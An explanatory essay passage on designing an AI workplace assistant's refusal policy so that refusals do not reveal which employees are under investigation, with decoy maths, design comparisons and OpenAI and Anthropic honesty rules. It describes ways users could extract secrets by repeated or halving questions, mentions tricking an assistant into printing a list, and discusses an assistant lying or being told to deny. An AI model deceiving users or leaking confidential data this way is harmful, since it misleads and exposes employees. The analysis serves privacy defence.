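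A compromise is to pick 950 other employees at random and refuse for them as well. An asker who knows the rule then knows that 50 of the 1,000 people on the refusal list are under investigation, so the probability for each is 5%. The other 9,000 employees get a truthful "no". If a company wants to protect $k$ people and is willing to let a refusal raise the probability to $p$, the number of decoys it needs is

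$$d = \frac{k(1-p)}{p}.$$

| Decoys | Total refused | Harmless answers lost | Probability of an investigation after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 450 | 500 | 450 | 10% |
| 950 | 1,000 | 950 | 5% |
| 4,950 | 5,000 | 4,950 | 1% |
| 9,950 | 10,000 | 9,950 | 0.5% |

The first few hundred decoys lower the probability the most. Going from none to 450 cuts it from 100% to 10%, while going from 4,950 to 9,950 cuts it only from 1% to 0.5%.

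The loss of 9,950 answers is also a maximum, because nobody will ask about every employee. If staff ask about only 200 colleagues in a year, chosen without regard to who is under investigation, refusing for everyone withholds about 199 harmless answers. Many of those questions would be idle curiosity, and a manager with a good reason to know could ask the personnel department. The more serious loss is the occasional warning. An employee about to travel with a colleague whom the company is investigating for assault would learn nothing from the assistant. But the company should cancel the trip or suspend the colleague rather than rely on the employee to ask.

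The 5% figure is misleading if the asker already knows something. If the asker thought a particular colleague had a 30% chance of being under investigation, a refusal should raise that estimate to about 82%, because the assistant always refuses for people under investigation and refuses for only 9.5% of the rest.

Patterns that everyone knows about cause the same problem. Suppose 40 of the 50 investigations are in a sales department of 500 people, and the staff have heard that something is wrong there. Decoys drawn at random would include about 44 innocent salespeople, so nearly half the salespeople on the list would be under investigation. Adding more decoys from sales would lower that share, but it would still be 8% if the assistant refused for the whole department.

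The random list also harms the decoys, who never agreed to be on it. A careful colleague would raise their estimate of the chance that each of the 950 is under investigation from 0.5% to 5%, and a careless one may assume that they all are. Refusing for everyone inconveniences everyone equally and makes no one look more suspicious. The company would need a strong reason to prefer the random list, such as often needing to confirm that particular people are in good standing.

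### Why the random group has to stay fixed

The assistant can't choose new decoys every time someone asks. If it did, it would refuse every question about the 50 people under investigation, but would refuse a question about any other person only 9.5% of the time, so a curious employee could tell the two groups apart by asking again.

| Refusals in a row for the same person | Innocent people who would get that many | Probability of an investigation |
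|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 5% |
| 2 | About 91 | 36% |
| 3 | About 9 | 85% |
| 4 | About 1 | 98% |

Four colleagues who each asked once and compared their replies would learn just as much. Telling a language model to refuse some questions at random has this flaw, because the model chooses again in each conversation. The company has to draw the names once and store them. It can give the assistant the combined list of 1,000 without marking which 50 are under investigation. Then even someone who tricked the assistant into printing the list would learn no more than its refusals already reveal.

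A list that never changes doesn't work either, because new investigations begin. If ten start next month, about nine will concern people for whom the assistant has been answering "no". If it starts refusing for only those nine, anyone who asked last month can identify all of them. To keep the probability at 5%, the company has to add 171 new decoys at the same time.

The company can't remove only the people whose investigations have ended, because their removal would show why they had been on the list. If everyone stayed on it and ten new investigations began every month, in just under three years the list would cover half of the 9,000 people it originally left out. The company could remove decoys at the same time as people whose investigations had ended, but the assistant would then raise a little suspicion about everyone removed. A random list therefore works best for facts that rarely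 change, such as whether someone had a conviction before joining the company.

### Public figures, public sources and missing files

The company could also base its rule on who the person is, where the answer comes from, or which files the assistant can open. The table compares these options with the two already described.

| Design | Who decides | What can still leak | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
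| Refuse a type of question for everyone | Whoever writes the list of questions | Answers to questions that the list misses | Up to 9,950 harmless answers |
| Refuse for all private individuals | Whoever judges who is a public figure | Secrets about public figures | Harmless facts about everyone else |
| Answer only from cited public sources | Publishers and search engines, in effect | Nothing secret, though public facts can still do harm | True answers that nobody has published |
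| Keep the fact out of the system | Whoever connects the files | Clues in other files | Up to 9,950 harmless answers, and help with the investigations |
| Add random refusals | Whoever draws the names | A 5% probability, or more with background knowledge | Up to 950 harmless answers |

Refusing only for private individuals doesn't protect secrets in public figures' private files. The rule seems natural because public figures have to accept more scrutiny, but that only makes their public records fair to discuss. Suppose the company decides that 20 of its executives are public figures and lets the assistant answer questions about them. If one is secretly under investigation, the assistant has to disclose it, lie or refuse. If it answers "no" about the other 19 and refuses only for her, it exposes her as surely as the refusal in the first example exposed the colleague.

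The assistant can avoid this by answering only from public sources and never consulting the file. It would then reply "I found no public report of an investigation" about all 20 executives, including the one under investigation, and the reply would be true each time. Under OpenAI's privacy rule, models should cite sources for personal data when possible, which is a step toward this approach.

The company could have the assistant use public sources to answer questions about any employee. If newspapers have named 5 of the 50 people under investigation, the assistant can report those cases with a citation and say it found nothing about the other 9,995 employees. Of these, 45 are under investigation, so the probability for each is 0.45%, slightly below the original 0.5%. The main danger is that people will take "no public report" to mean "no investigation".

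When an assistant relies on public sources, its refusals don't reveal a secret, but its answers can still do harm. Grok, for example, gave out home addresses and named its sources for some of them. A company that uses public sources therefore still needs its assistant to refuse certain types of question for everyone.

Unlike any rule about questions, keeping the investigation files out of the assistant's reach works even if the assistant doesn't recognise the question. However someone rewords it, the assistant can truthfully reply that it has no access to the files. It also holds no secret that it might avoid in its other writing, as some models avoided a secret number.

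Other files may still contain clues. If the assistant can read calendars and tells an employee that a colleague meets the company's employment lawyers every Tuesday, the employee can guess why. The investigators also lose an assistant that could summarise their evidence, unless the company gives them a separate one. That drawback is small compared with the others, since perhaps a dozen people need such an assistant. For an employer that controls its own files, this design is usually the best of the five. It is less useful to the developer of a general chatbot, who can't easily remove everything sensitive from the training data or the web.

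### Declining when the truth is harmless

All these designs make an assistant withhold a truthful "no" about at least some people with nothing to hide. *Meta-Honesty*, a 2018 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, examines the same problem for humans. Someone who never lies can still keep a secret by declining to answer, but only if they also decline when the truth is harmless. Yudkowsky calls this "Glomarizing", after the CIA's "neither confirm nor deny" reply.

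Yudkowsky thought this too demanding as a complete solution for people. Someone who might one day hide a fugitive would have to start refusing, years in advance, to say who was in the house. He proposed instead that people be at least as honest as an unusually honest person normally is, and completely honest about when they would lie. Someone following this standard would truthfully tell a friend whether they would lie to protect a fugitive, even though they might lie to the police at the door.

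The first approach is easier for software than for people. An assistant can give the same refusal to thousands of questions without straining friendships, and the company can set the rule before there is anything to hide.

Claude needs such a rule more than ChatGPT does, because Anthropic gives Claude almost no permission to lie, while OpenAI gives its models some. OpenAI's 2025 Spec ranks responses from best to worst as a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, an outright lie, and the disclosure of confidential information. If even a refusal would reveal the information, the model should reply as if it didn't know it. It may do this only when the information is explicitly marked as confidential or a user is clearly trying to trick it.

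OpenAI acknowledges that one refusal can reveal only the answer to one yes-or-no question, but that someone can keep asking. Suppose only one of the 10,000 employees were under investigation, and the assistant said "no" about any group that didn't include that person and refused otherwise. Someone could then find that person with 14 questions by repeatedly halving the staff list.

Under OpenAI's ranking, an early answer can also force an assistant to lie later. The personnel assistant truthfully said "no" about a dozen employees before anyone mentioned the colleague under investigation. By then a refusal would reveal the investigation, so under that ranking the assistant should pretend not to know. Under Anthropic's rules it has no acceptable reply. If it had refused from the first question, it would not have needed to lie under either company's rules.

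An employer might prefer the assistant to deny every investigation. OpenAI treats truthfulness as a default that explicit instructions can override, although a company that uses a model to mislead people may break OpenAI's usage policies. But employees who knew the rule would learn nothing from the denials, as with the databases that lie to protect a diagnosis. Employees who didn't know it would wrongly trust 50 of the denials. Refusing to answer about anyone gives the same protection without the false statements.

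The strongest case against refusing for everyone is that of an innocent employee who wants the assistant to deny a rumour about them. The company could offer a letter of clearance to anyone who asks. If 100 innocent employees get one, the probability that any other employee is under investigation barely changes. But if 9,000 get one, the remaining 1,000 include all 50 people under investigation, so the probability for each of them is 5%, the same as on the random list. Economists call this effect unravelling, because each letter makes the people without one look worse. The company could limit it by issuing letters only when there is a specific accusation to answer, and by sending them privately to the person who needs to know.

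Yudkowsky's second idea also helps, since the company can be open about its rule even if it must keep the facts secret. OpenAI's rules could prevent this, because a model should avoid confirming or denying that it has confidential instructions unless authorised to. But OpenAI encourages developers to mark which parts of their instructions the model may share. If the company marks the refusal rule as shareable and an employee asks whether the assistant would reveal that a particular colleague was under investigation, the assistant can truthfully reply that it wouldn't, and that it doesn't say whether anyone is under investigation.
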